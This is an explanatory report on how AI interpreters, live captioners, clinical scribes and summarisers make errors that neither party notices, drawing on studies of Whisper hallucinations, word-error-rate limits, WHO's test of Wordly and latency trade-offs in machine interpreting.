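# Undetected errors when AI interprets, transcribes or summarises between people

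## Why can neither side see the error?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that conveys or condenses what one person says for another. Some interpret between languages, while others caption speech for people who cannot hear it, draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, or summarise a meeting for a colleague who missed it. All of them replace a source (what somebody said or wrote) with an output (what the system delivered in its place), and sometimes the output is wrong. It may contain a hallucination, which is content with no basis in the source, or an omission, where content from the source is missing. It may also contain a wrong word or a speaker attribution error, which credits words to a person who did not say them. A silent error is a mistake in the output that neither party notices at the time.

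By late 2026, machine interpreting was in everyday use. It automatically translates live speech into speech or captions in another language, and it comes with phones, earbuds and video calls. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, announced Google's newest version on 2 December. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, it covers more than 70 languages, and Google says the wait before translated speech begins has fallen from more than three seconds to under two. Google's video-call service, Meet, had expanded translation to 63 languages in October. Each participant turns translation on for themselves and gets it as audio and captions, according to Steele (2026), in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*, so a speaker may never hear what the others are hearing. Apple offers Live Translation through its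 AirPods, and Habib tested the feature for the British consumer body Which? in *We tested Apple’s Live Translation feature*.

In medicine, the common product is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Large Language Models in Surgery* calls this perhaps the most widely adopted use of language models in health records, and lists Abridge, Nuance's DAX Copilot, DeepScribe, and tools that the record-software makers Epic and Oracle Health have built themselves. Good counts of users are scarce. In a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% used a scribe, mostly one from Heidi Health, and another 39% meant to adopt one soon. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that more than half of surveyed US physicians now use AI daily, but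 that figure covers all uses, including literature searches, so it is at best an upper limit for scribes.

### One consultation, from both chairs

In an invented example, a doctor who speaks only English is treating a patient who speaks only Spanish, using a phone app to interpret. The doctor has prescribed steroid tablets, which patients have to come off gradually, and says, "You can't stop these tablets once you feel better." The app's speech recogniser misses the faint "t" and transcribes "can't" as "can". The patient then hears, in clear, friendly Spanish, that she can stop the tablets once she feels better.

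The patient has never taken steroids, and the advice sounds reasonable. It surprises her a little because her last doctor always told her to finish the box, so she hesitates and says a drawn-out "Ah... bueno". The phone translates this as "Okay, good" in an even voice. The doctor thinks she has understood, asks if there are any questions, hears "no", and ends the appointment. Four days later she feels better and stops taking the steroids.

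The doctor knows the original words but not how the phone translated them, while the patient knows only the translation. Each took part in a conversation that made sense from beginning to end, but the two conversations were different, and only the phone handled both versions.

### How people usually catch a misunderstanding

Ordinary talk is full of small misunderstandings, and people fix most of them so quickly that they hardly notice. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), gives the standard account of how they do this. It uses "grounding" for the joint work by which two people come to believe that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, speaker A says something for B to consider. In the acceptance phase, B gives A some evidence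 of having understood it. If the evidence looks wrong, they carry out a repair, in which B asks again or A rephrases.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. A nod or an "uh huh" is sometimes enough. A relevant next turn is stronger evidence, because an answer that fits the question suggests that the other person understood it. The most basic evidence is continued attention, which speakers mostly monitor by watching the listener's face. When exact wording matters, people read it back. In one of the chapter's transcripts, a caller gives an address as forty-nine, the other person repeats "forty-one", and the caller immediately corrects the digit. Customers phoning British directory enquiries read the number back in over 70% of cases.

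With an intermediary, every step still takes place, but B receives a different utterance from the one A presented. B's evidence of understanding is sincere, but it concerns the utterance B received, and it passes through the system again on its way back to A. A doctor can conclude that a Spanish-speaking patient has understood only if the translations of the doctor's English and the patient's Spanish reply are both accurate, and the doctor cannot check either one.

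Translating the reply makes an error even harder to notice, because signs of trouble are often small. In the invented consultation, the patient's doubt lay entirely in a pause and a drawn-out vowel, and the translated "Okay, good" had neither. A read-back would probably have exposed the error, since "So I can stop when I feel better?" is hard to miss. But people read things back when they think the wording is critical, and the patient had no reason to think so. Even a read-back can fail. The Spanish verb *dejar* means both to leave and to give up, so the system might translate a patient's question about whether to *dejar* the tablets as "So I leave them?", and a doctor could easily say yes.

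Two people in the same room can still see each other, so a confused look may alert them to an error. But the delay in translation makes that look harder to interpret. If the Spanish comes two seconds after the English, the patient frowns later still, perhaps when the doctor has already started the next sentence. The doctor may not be able to tell whether the patient is frowning at the advice or at the phone translating it.

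Conversation normally seems to rely heavily on repair. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a 2015 comparison of languages by Dingemanse and colleagues in which somebody started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian argues that putting AI between people leaves the rate of misunderstanding roughly unchanged but lowers the rate at which they catch it. The argument is conceptual and draws on other people's findings, with no new measurements, but it fits what researchers saw in older, typed systems. Yamashita and Ishida (2005), in *Analyzing Misconceptions in Multilingual Computer-Mediated Communication*, found many misconceptions in real online conversations conducted through machine translation. In an experiment with groups of three from China, Korea and Japan, *Difficulties in establishing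 common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation* (2009) compared machine-translated talk in the participants' own languages with talk in English, their shared second language.

A human interpreter is also the only one who understands both sides, but can help clear up misunderstandings. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, points out that interpreters ask for a repetition, say that they may have misheard, or simplify under pressure. Current machine systems, he writes, typically deliver the most probable output when the input is unclear, without signalling any doubt to the listener.

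### Inside the intermediary

The lost "t" also shows how a small slip becomes a confident-sounding sentence. The traditional design for machine interpreting is a cascade of separate models. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a translation model turns that text into the other language, and a synthetic voice reads out the result. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) describes errors propagating down this chain. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) notes that in the plain version the translation model receives only text, so it cannot correct the transcription. In this case, only speech recognition made an error. "You can stop these tablets" is good English, so the translation model renders it faithfully, and the voice reads the result in the same assured tone it would use for a correct sentence.

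The alternative is a direct system, a single model that takes in speech and produces the translation without a written text in between. Google's documentation for *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the predecessor of the December release, describes an "audio-to-audio model" that also returns a transcript. In a halfway design, one model transcribes the speech and then translates it with access to both the transcription and the original audio, so in principle it can recover from its own transcription errors.

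It is unclear whether direct systems make fewer mistakes than cascades. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a single speech-and-language model scored 0.838 for translation quality into English on one test set, and a three-stage cascade scored 0.646. A two-stage cascade came first when the scoring used the spoken output instead of the text. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that cascades did better across several language pairs and recording conditions in the 2024 and 2025 evaluation campaigns of IWSLT, the main conference on spoken language translation, though those campaigns predate the current products.

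The benchmark's results were much clearer on naturalness. For speech translated out of English, the single models scored 4.32 and 3.65 on an automatic rating of how natural the voice sounds, while the cascades scored 2.66 and 2.41. A more natural voice is more comfortable to listen to, but it does not help listeners detect errors. Listeners who cannot judge the words have only the delivery to go on, and it now sounds fine whether or not the translation is correct.

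One developer testing the preview of Google's translator reported, in *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, that the spoken translation lost its final words while the written transcript was complete or nearly so. This is a single report about a preview, but it shows how an error could go unnoticed. If "take this every day unless you feel dizzy" were cut to "take this every day", the listener would still hear a complete instruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the model card for the same family, warns that language detection can be unreliable with non-native accents, similar languages and quick switches between languages.

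### Who could check what

To catch an error by comparing the output with the source, someone needs access to both. Who has that access varies greatly by setting.

| Setting | The speaker | The person relying on the output | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted conversation | Knows the source; cannot understand the output | Understands the output; cannot understand the source | A bilingual person, if one happens to be present |
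| Live captions for a deaf reader | Could read the captions, but is busy talking and may not see the screen | Sees the captions and the speaker's face; cannot compare them with the sound | Any hearing person who can see the screen |
| Clinical note by an AI scribe | The clinician can read the draft against memory before signing; the patient may never see it | A later clinician sees only the note | Someone with the recording, if the clinic kept it |
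| Summary for an absent colleague | Those who attended could spot a mistake, if they read it | Sees only the summary | Someone with the recording or transcript |

Interpreting is the worst case, because normally nobody can compare the interpretation with what was said. In the other settings someone could make that comparison, but may not. Hearing people at a meeting have little reason to watch captions they don't need, and those who attended have little reason to read the summary. Only the AI scribe's normal procedure includes a check. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the draft as something for the clinician "to review, edit, and sign". This check is a different task from the dictation it replaced, in which the clinician composes the note aloud. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe works from the whole conversation through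 several stages of processing, so the clinician has to judge a text they did not compose.

Live use makes errors even harder to catch. A translator working on a contract can look up a term, go back to the source and send the draft to a colleague. Fantinuoli's definition of machine interpreting rules these checks out, because the output is for immediate use and cannot be edited or revised afterwards. In simultaneous mode, the system has to start translating before the speaker has finished the sentence. Unless someone is recording, there is nothing to replay. Stopping to check is also socially risky. Clark and Brennan observe that even brief delays carry meaning in live conversation, and that a long gap can look as if someone is dropping out or implying something worse. And when the translation starts in under two seconds, no second person can check a sentence before the listener hears it.

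### Errors that show and errors that don't

A listener who can't compare the output with the original has to judge it on its own, and some errors are easier to notice than others. Some output is garbled, such as "You can stop these stables wants you feel", and anyone can tell that something has gone wrong and ask again. Other output is well formed but odd in context. If the recogniser had turned "tablets" into "tables", the patient would have heard a fluent sentence about furniture and would probably have noticed the mistake. Plausible errors are the hardest to notice. "You can stop these tablets once you feel better" is grammatical, on topic and the kind of thing doctors say.

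Whether an error is noticeable depends on the listener. A pharmacist would have found that last sentence odd at once. But people mostly turn to an intermediary because they don't know the language, can't hear what was said or weren't in the room, so they lack the knowledge to spot its mistakes. The same applies to product reviews. Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, found that Apple's system worked in the real world "without embarrassing mistakes". Unless somebody present knew both languages, that verdict covers only the mistakes people noticed.

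The usual accuracy measures are blind to this distinction. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. "Can" for "can't" is one wrong word out of nine, the same as "tables" for "tablets", and in a consultation of 900 words either one adds about 0.1 percentage points. What matters here is a product of two quantities:

silent errors = errors × share not noticed

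Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 10 errors in 100 sentences and its users notice 6, leaving 4 undetected. A better system makes only 5 errors, but its output is so fluent that users notice just 1, which again leaves 4 undetected. The error rate has halved, but users are still misinformed by the same number of errors. They may well check less, because they now see one mistake where they used to see six.

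Real systems may not follow this path. The share of errors that go unnoticed might stay the same as accuracy improves, in which case silent errors would fall in proportion to total errors. Silent errors also can't outnumber total errors, so once the better system makes fewer than 4 mistakes in 100 sentences, it leaves fewer silent errors than the old one, even if nobody notices any of them. This count treats all mistakes alike, though a wrong instruction about steroids is usually more serious than a wrong greeting.

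## How does a transcript come to contain words that nobody said?

In the invented consultation, "can't" became "can" partly because the "t" was faint and partly because speech recognisers also take into account which words usually go together. They need to do this because different words can sound the same. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (Hernandez, Luna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of French *sans* (without), *sang* (blood) and *cent* (hundred), which only the context can tell apart. Relying on which words usually go together can also lead a recogniser to add words that nobody said.

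### How a recogniser chooses words

Older designs keep the two kinds of evidence in separate models and score each candidate sentence on both. *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech* (2026) gives a typical formula. In words, it is:

score = log(fit to the sound) + α × log(likelihood as text) + β × number of words

An acoustic model computes the fit to the sound, which is the probability of the sentence given the recording. A language model computes the likelihood as text by estimating how probable each word is after the few words before it. The weight α sets how much the language model counts, and β adds a small bonus for each word. The sentence with the highest score becomes the transcript.

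The doctor says, "You can't stop these tablets once you feel better." The versions with "can" and "can't" both have nine words, so the bonus cancels out. With α at 1, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives the "can" version three times the probability of the "can't" version.

| Recording | Word | Fit to the sound | Relative likelihood as text | Product |
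|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | can't | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Clear | can | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Faint | can't | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Faint | can | 0.45 | 3 | 1.35 |

In the faint recording, the sound still fits "can't" slightly better, but "can" comes out more than twice as likely overall. The right word gets into the transcript only if the sound favours it more strongly than the language model favours the wrong one. Here the language model favours "can" by three to one, so the sound would have to favour "can't" by more than that.

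The sound might have to favour a rare name by thousands to one before a recogniser chooses it over more common words. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran five minutes of conversational speech from each of 13 young British men through CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's popular recogniser Whisper. It transcribed "Eccleshill", a district of Bradford, as "a cool little", and "Gurmukhi", the script Sikhs use for Punjabi, as "good monkey". A recogniser can also add a negation, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

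Most current recognisers combine the evidence from the audio and from language patterns inside a single network. Whisper has an encoder, which turns the audio into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on both the audio and the text so far, so there is no separate α to lower. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. When the audio offers little evidence, the decoder relies on patterns from its training and still writes fluent text.

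A newer design connects a speech encoder to a ready-made large language model. According to *NLE* (2026), this helps with rare words and poor sound, but these systems can produce plausible but incorrect text when the sound is weak or ambiguous. They sometimes make errors even when the sound is good enough. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collected cases in which recognisers translated part of a mixed Mandarin-English sentence instead of transcribing it, or carried out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down.

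Still, a recogniser should use context. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy English recordings. The participants got 85.6% of the words right, while a large Whisper model got 94.1%. Two older recognisers with much weaker language modelling got 58.2% and 70.2%, though they had also been trained on far less noisy speech.

The human listeners could mark a passage as incomprehensible, which recognisers usually cannot do. In the British recordings, Harrington and her co-authors could not make out 69 passages. CrisperWhisper produced text for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

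### Silence, noise and pauses

A recording with no speech is the extreme case of weak audio. The correct transcript is empty, but Whisper was trained to write fluent text and often produces words anyway. Zolkepli tested its large-v3 version on recordings without speech, and it produced words on 62% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 clips of music and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Much of this output was stock phrases such as "thank you for watching", which presumably come from online videos in the training data. Large-v3 is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month by Zolkepli's count, eight times as many as its nearest open competitor.

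Whisper has a built-in filter that discards text when the estimated probability of "no speech" is high enough. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) ran Whisper's large-v3 model with the filter on, and it still produced text for 44% of 800 clips of everyday sounds. They point out that the same decoder produces both the text and the no-speech estimate, so the filter is not an independent check.

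Noise before or after speech can also cause hallucinations, even when the speech itself is clear. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both, a method already known to be effective at causing hallucinations.

Developers can train a recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking, but it may then miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, which had non-speech audio in its training data, produced words on only 9% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds. But when a synthetic voice spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the Malay version transcribed only 41% of them, compared with 70% for the standard model. Zolkepli got better results by training on both silence and genuine examples of those phrases. Hallucination on room noise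 fell from 62% to 2%, and recovery of the spoken phrases rose to 83%. However, the new model produced words on 48% of a set of real-world clips without speech, and its average accuracy across 58 languages fell.

### How clumsy mistakes become fluent

Speech recognisers tidy up grammar, which can make their errors harder to notice than garbled text. In the British recordings, a speaker broke off twice in "I don't know- pop culture is-", and CrisperWhisper transcribed this as "I don't know what pop culture is", a complete statement that he never made.

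Many products then pass the transcript to a language model for correction, often without the audio. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a medical dictation. The speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". A pharmacist would probably have queried that, because it isn't a word. The corrector changed it to "oxycontin", which is a real drug, but an opioid. When the same model also had the audio, it got the name right.

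The researchers also gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash its own drafts to correct, with instructions to leave a passage alone if in doubt. Without the audio, it introduced an error into 13% of the medical drafts that had been correct. In one of them, "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". The figure was 16% for Russian audiobooks and 32% for synthetic Russian speech. With the audio, it was between 1% and 3% on all three. Some of the changes counted as errors were only changes of spelling, and a second model, which rarely edited anything, showed no consistent pattern. Still, a step most people would think of as proofreading can make a transcript both less accurate and more convincing. Translation and note-writing models can further hide clumsy wording in the original transcript.

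### *Careless Whisper*

The best-known study of invented speech, *Careless Whisper* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, through OpenAI's transcription service. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The 437 participants talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales.

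The researchers had noticed that the text Whisper invented usually changed from one run to the next, so they transcribed the recordings twice. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about egg wash. The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was the same both times.

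Those recordings produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and 38% of these contained what the researchers call explicit harms. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotyping appeared in 19%; made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%; and "false authority", such as invented web addresses, in 8%. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and the transcript added a "blood-soaked stroller". The category of harm is broad and also includes a "Thank you for watching!" added to the end of a sentence about Cinderella.

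The rate of about 1% is per sentence, so the risk for a whole interview is much higher. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on a linguistics blog, calculates that an interview of 100 segments would have only a 37% chance of containing no hallucinations (0.99^100). That assumes hallucinations occur independently. If they cluster in noisy recordings, more interviews would contain none and the others would contain several each.

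Hallucinations appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared only participants who were similar in age, education and other characteristics. They attributed the difference to pauses. On average, 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the controls. Recordings with hallucinations also had a slightly larger non-vocal share than those without, at 29% against 26%.

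Pauses therefore seem to be only part of the explanation. In the study's statistical model, going from 15% to 41% non-vocal time raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Having aphasia raises them by about a further 44%, although that estimate is less certain.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and when the researchers ran the 187 recordings again in December, it hallucinated on only 12 of them. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI didn't hallucinate on any of the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper hallucinated on them, so the test could not show whether the other services hallucinate on different recordings.

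### What has improved since then

Later tests found the same problem in recognisers that OpenAI didn't make. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any text that matched nothing in the sound. Each of the seven recognisers hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. Everyday rates would be far lower, because the researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. The recognisers date from June 2025 or earlier and include no commercial services, so the best products of late 2026 may well do better.

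Whisper large-v2 hallucinated on 44% of these clips, and its successor, large-v3, on 24%. The hallucinations were mostly short, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common. In a conversation, an invented "okay" can do harm because it looks like the sign of understanding that the other person is waiting for.

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 models on material ranging from audiobooks to court hearings and medical consultations. The models hallucinated more when noise was added and when the audio differed more from the clean audiobook speech used as the baseline. In one recording from a home, someone said "ripped ocean jumper", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "Thank you."

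Invented sentences now seem to be rare in transcripts of good recordings. Harrington and her co-authors tested CrisperWhisper on 65 minutes of British speech, recorded in a quiet room with a microphone on each speaker. They found only one error that resembled a hallucination, a 15-word passage that appeared twice in the transcript. The system also left out one 11-second stretch of about 50 words. This is a favourable case, because CrisperWhisper's developers designed it to hallucinate less.

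Recognisers also make ordinary word errors, though error rates have fallen from 20–30% in 2005 to about 4.4% for the leaders on a standard public ranking. In the British transcripts, about 10% of the text was wrong. Most of the 1,341 errors were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 26.5% of the substitutions made sense, sounded like the original and changed the meaning. There were about 210 of these plausible errors, or roughly three for every minute of speech. Many were minor, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that", but a reader would have had trouble spotting any of them.

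### Whose speech suffers most

The gap between speakers with aphasia and the control group remained after the 2023 update. Of the recordings that had originally caused hallucinations, 9 of the 92 from speakers with aphasia still did so in December, compared with 3 of the 95 from the control group. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the update closed the gap.

The effect of accent is harder to isolate. All 13 British speakers had non-standard accents, so there is no way to tell from their 10% error rate how much the accents contributed. An earlier study by Harrington compared two accents and found that recognisers did worse on West Yorkshire English than on standard southern English. Most of the errors for the southern speakers were missing words, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were wrong words.

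Errors in names add to the burden on some communities. CrisperWhisper got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once in three attempts. Someone checking a transcript might see a name spelled correctly on one page and not suspect that it appears as "Brazil" on the next.

People who switch languages within a sentence may face much higher error rates. On recordings of Malaysian speech, which often mixes Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil, Zolkepli measured a word error rate of 31.8% for Whisper large-v3, compared with 3.5% on English audiobooks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language switching, because audiobooks are about the easiest material to transcribe. But a customer who chose the product for its 3.5% error rate would get far more errors than expected on speech like this.

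Large-v3 barely works for some languages. Zolkepli tested 20 recordings in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters instead of words. Large-v3 scored 0.01 for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, or about one wrong character in a hundred. It scored 1.44 for Somali, 1.58 for Khmer and 1.81 for Amharic. A score above 1 means more errors than characters in the correct text. An Amharic speaker would presumably notice output that bad, but someone who received only a fluent English translation of it might not.

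### What word error rate leaves out

As the steroid example showed, WER gives every wrong word the same weight, and it treats missing and added words the same way. Harrington and colleagues point out that "I was home" and "I was not at home" get the same score as transcripts of "I was at home", though in a police interview the added "not" could destroy an alibi.

Most people would recognise "orchestra violence" as a mistake for "orchestra violins", an example from Koenecke and colleagues. An invented sentence about a crime could get about the same error score and permanently change what readers think of the speaker.

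*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) checked WER against medical judgement. Two clinicians compared 298 faulty transcriptions with what patients had said, and rated how much each would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked these ratings poorly, and so did measures designed to compare meaning. The clinicians gave the same rating in 79% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

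A small change in WER can also come with a large change in risk. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3 and had a language model turn the transcripts into structured notes. Mild, steady noise raised the WER only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes that an AI judge rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one example of the effect of noise, a patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript left out the "don't". Even without added noise, the transcripts of 19% of the consultations got the negation wrong in at least one medically relevant statement.

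Word error rate (WER) can improve while correct transcripts get worse. When Gemini corrected its own drafts of medical transcripts without the audio, their overall WER fell by 0.88 points, but Gemini introduced errors into 13% of the drafts that had been correct. Part of the improvement came from joining split words. The reference transcripts had "postoperative" where the drafts had "post operative", so joining the words lowered WER even though the difference wouldn't matter to a doctor.

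WER can't be calculated for a recording of silence, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Most test collections avoid this problem by including only clips that contain speech, which hides hallucinations. Zolkepli searched two collections for clips on which large-v3 got stuck in a loop or produced words where there was no speech. These made up 0.41% of the clips in GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube audio cut to the spoken parts. They made up 54.7% of the clips in AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but keeps the noise and silence.

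## How often does machine interpreting go wrong, and in what ways?

A machine interpreter can mishear, like any speech recogniser, and can then mistranslate. How often it gets the meaning wrong depends heavily on the languages and the kind of speech. In one test from early 2026, the best system did better than most human interpreters on a prepared speech but worse than most on an interview. In another test, a popular app made medically important errors in about half of the passages it translated into Burmese and Swahili.

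### WHO's test of Wordly

Some World Health Organization (WHO) departments wanted to use AI at meetings with little money for interpreters, so WHO's interpreting team tested Wordly, a commercial cascade service. The team released the results in 2025 as the *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*.

The team chose 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of WHO's official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The speeches averaged just under three minutes. Wordly interpreted each one into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations. The testers told Wordly which language to expect for 12 of the speeches and left it to identify the language of the other six.

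Graders divided each interpretation into segments of one or two sentences and scored each segment 1 (good), 0.5 (poor) or 0 (unacceptable). They marked the content, and considered wording and voice only where these affected the meaning. An interpretation with three good segments, four poor ones and three unacceptable ones would score 50%, below the pass mark of 75%.

Scores averaged 46% and ranged from 5% to 83%. Only one interpretation, of an Australian speech from English into French, reached the pass mark. Speeches in English scored highest, at 54% on average, and speeches in French scored lowest, at 36%. The graders also counted "reputational risks", meaning passages that could expose a speaker to ridicule, cause a diplomatic incident or disrupt the meeting. They found 228, with at least one in every interpretation. WHO considered one enough to disqualify an interpretation, so none of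 the 90 was acceptable by that standard.

The errors came from different stages of the cascade, and some would have been much easier to notice than others.

| What the speaker said | What Wordly delivered | Probable stage | Could a listener notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal mortality fell "by about 70%" (Arabic) | It fell "to about 70%" (French, Russian) | Translation | No |
| Hepatitis (French) | Ebola (Arabic) | Probably translation | Only with knowledge of the subject |
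| Stratified health (Chinese) | "Airplane health" (all languages) | Speech recognition | Yes |
| Haiti | "Heidy" (all languages) | Speech recognition | Yes |
| "Joy Bangla", the national slogan of Bangladesh | The name of the Chair, as a woman | Translation | Yes, if they could see the Chair, who was a man |
| The last sentences of some speeches | Nothing | Delay in the whole cascade | Only if the speech seemed unfinished |

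WHO suggested the stage at which some of these errors arose, and comparing the output languages gives clues about others. "Airplane health" appeared in every output language, so the mistake probably happened before translation. The Chinese words for "tiered" (*fēnjí*) and "airplane" (*fēijī*) also sound alike. "To about 70%" appeared only in French and Russian, which suggests that Wordly recognised the Arabic correctly and then mistranslated it. If 100 women used to die, a fall *by* 70% leaves 30 deaths, while a fall *to* 70% leaves 70.

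One error was obvious to listeners but not to readers. When the Spanish delegate spoke of terrorist attacks by Hamas, "Hamas" became the meaningless word "Ifer" in the Arabic audio and the US in the written transcript.

Much of Wordly's output was plainly bad. For one Chinese speech, graders who knew no Chinese scored the interpretations without the original, judging only whether they could understand them, and the average was 35%. Delegates would have known something was wrong with an interpretation like that. But graders working this way would have had no reason to object to "to about 70%".

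The test has serious limits. It covers one product, and the team deliberately chose speeches with strong accents, acronyms, figures and cultural references, half of them very fast. Most graders came from WHO's own language service, whose work the product might replace, though teachers from the University of Geneva helped. When no grader knew both languages, the graders relied on an English translation of the speech. Nobody graded human interpreters on the same scale, so we can't tell how far 46% is below a human score.

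WHO concluded that AI interpreting was not fit for meetings with outsiders. It allowed the technology at internal meetings and recommended that staff who understood the languages attend.

### Speaking before the sentence ends

Delay caused the missing final sentences. Wordly was at times more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, whereas a human interpreter is usually no more than five seconds behind, according to WHO. Translating sooner would shorten the delay but cause new errors, because languages order words differently.

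*Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence that begins "I met the man" and goes on to describe his red hat and blue suitcase. In Japanese, "met" comes at the end, so an interpreter can't say it until the speaker has finished describing the man. Translating German into English can be harder, because the speaker may not have said the verb yet. A system that follows a fixed rule, such as always staying three words behind, may then have to invent one.

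A German patient might tell a doctor, "Ich nehme die Tabletten seit dem Wochenende nicht mehr" (word for word, "I take the tablets since the weekend no more"). Until the last two words, "I've been taking the tablets since the weekend" is a good translation. A system that waits for the whole sentence gets it right but falls behind, while one that speaks early gives the doctor the opposite of what the patient means and then has to correct it.

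Interpreting software that speaks aloud can add a correction, but it can't remove what the listener has already heard. Captioning software can change the text on the screen, but the doctor may already have read the first version. Slator, a language-industry research firm, warns that frequent rewriting can make captions harder to understand even when the final version is accurate. DeepL hosts Slator's evaluation of captions on its website, and the evaluation included two of DeepL's own products.

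Many systems never revise their output. One is Babelfish, an open model for English and Chinese by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Babelfish*, some of whom work for Timekettle, a maker of translation devices. It receives speech in chunks of about a third of a second, and after each chunk it either adds to the translation or waits. To teach it when to wait, the researchers took finished translations and had another model score each word, given only the audio up to a certain point. They treated a word as ready for release when:

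log(probability given the audio so far) ≥ log(probability given all the audio) − 1

In other words, the word had to be at least 37% as likely as it would be once the whole sentence was known. In one example from the paper, a word's score rises from −7.969 to −0.537 within a single chunk, so its probability rises from about 0.03% to 58%. If a patient's German sentence translates as "I stopped taking the tablets at the weekend", "stopped" would get a low score until the patient said "nicht mehr". From many such examples, a model can learn which sentences are worth waiting for. But in live use it has only the audio up to that point, so it can still guess wrong.

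Koshkin and colleagues' own model has a special "wait" token that competes with ordinary words. When they made waiting less attractive, the model answered sooner, but the translation often got worse. The trade-off is harder to see between products, because some are simply better than others. Deng and colleagues tested four commercial services around 1 November 2026, and got these results for scientific talks from English into Chinese:

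| Service | Average delay | Quality (COMET, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (Google) | 2.0 seconds | 83.1 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 (ByteDance) | 2.5 seconds | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate (Alibaba) | 4.1 seconds | 86.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate (OpenAI) | 4.5 seconds | 84.1 |

COMET is an automatic score from a model trained on human ratings of translations. The fastest service had the lowest score, but the slowest ranked only third. The researchers connected from mainland China and reached the Google and OpenAI services through proxies, which probably added to those services' delays.

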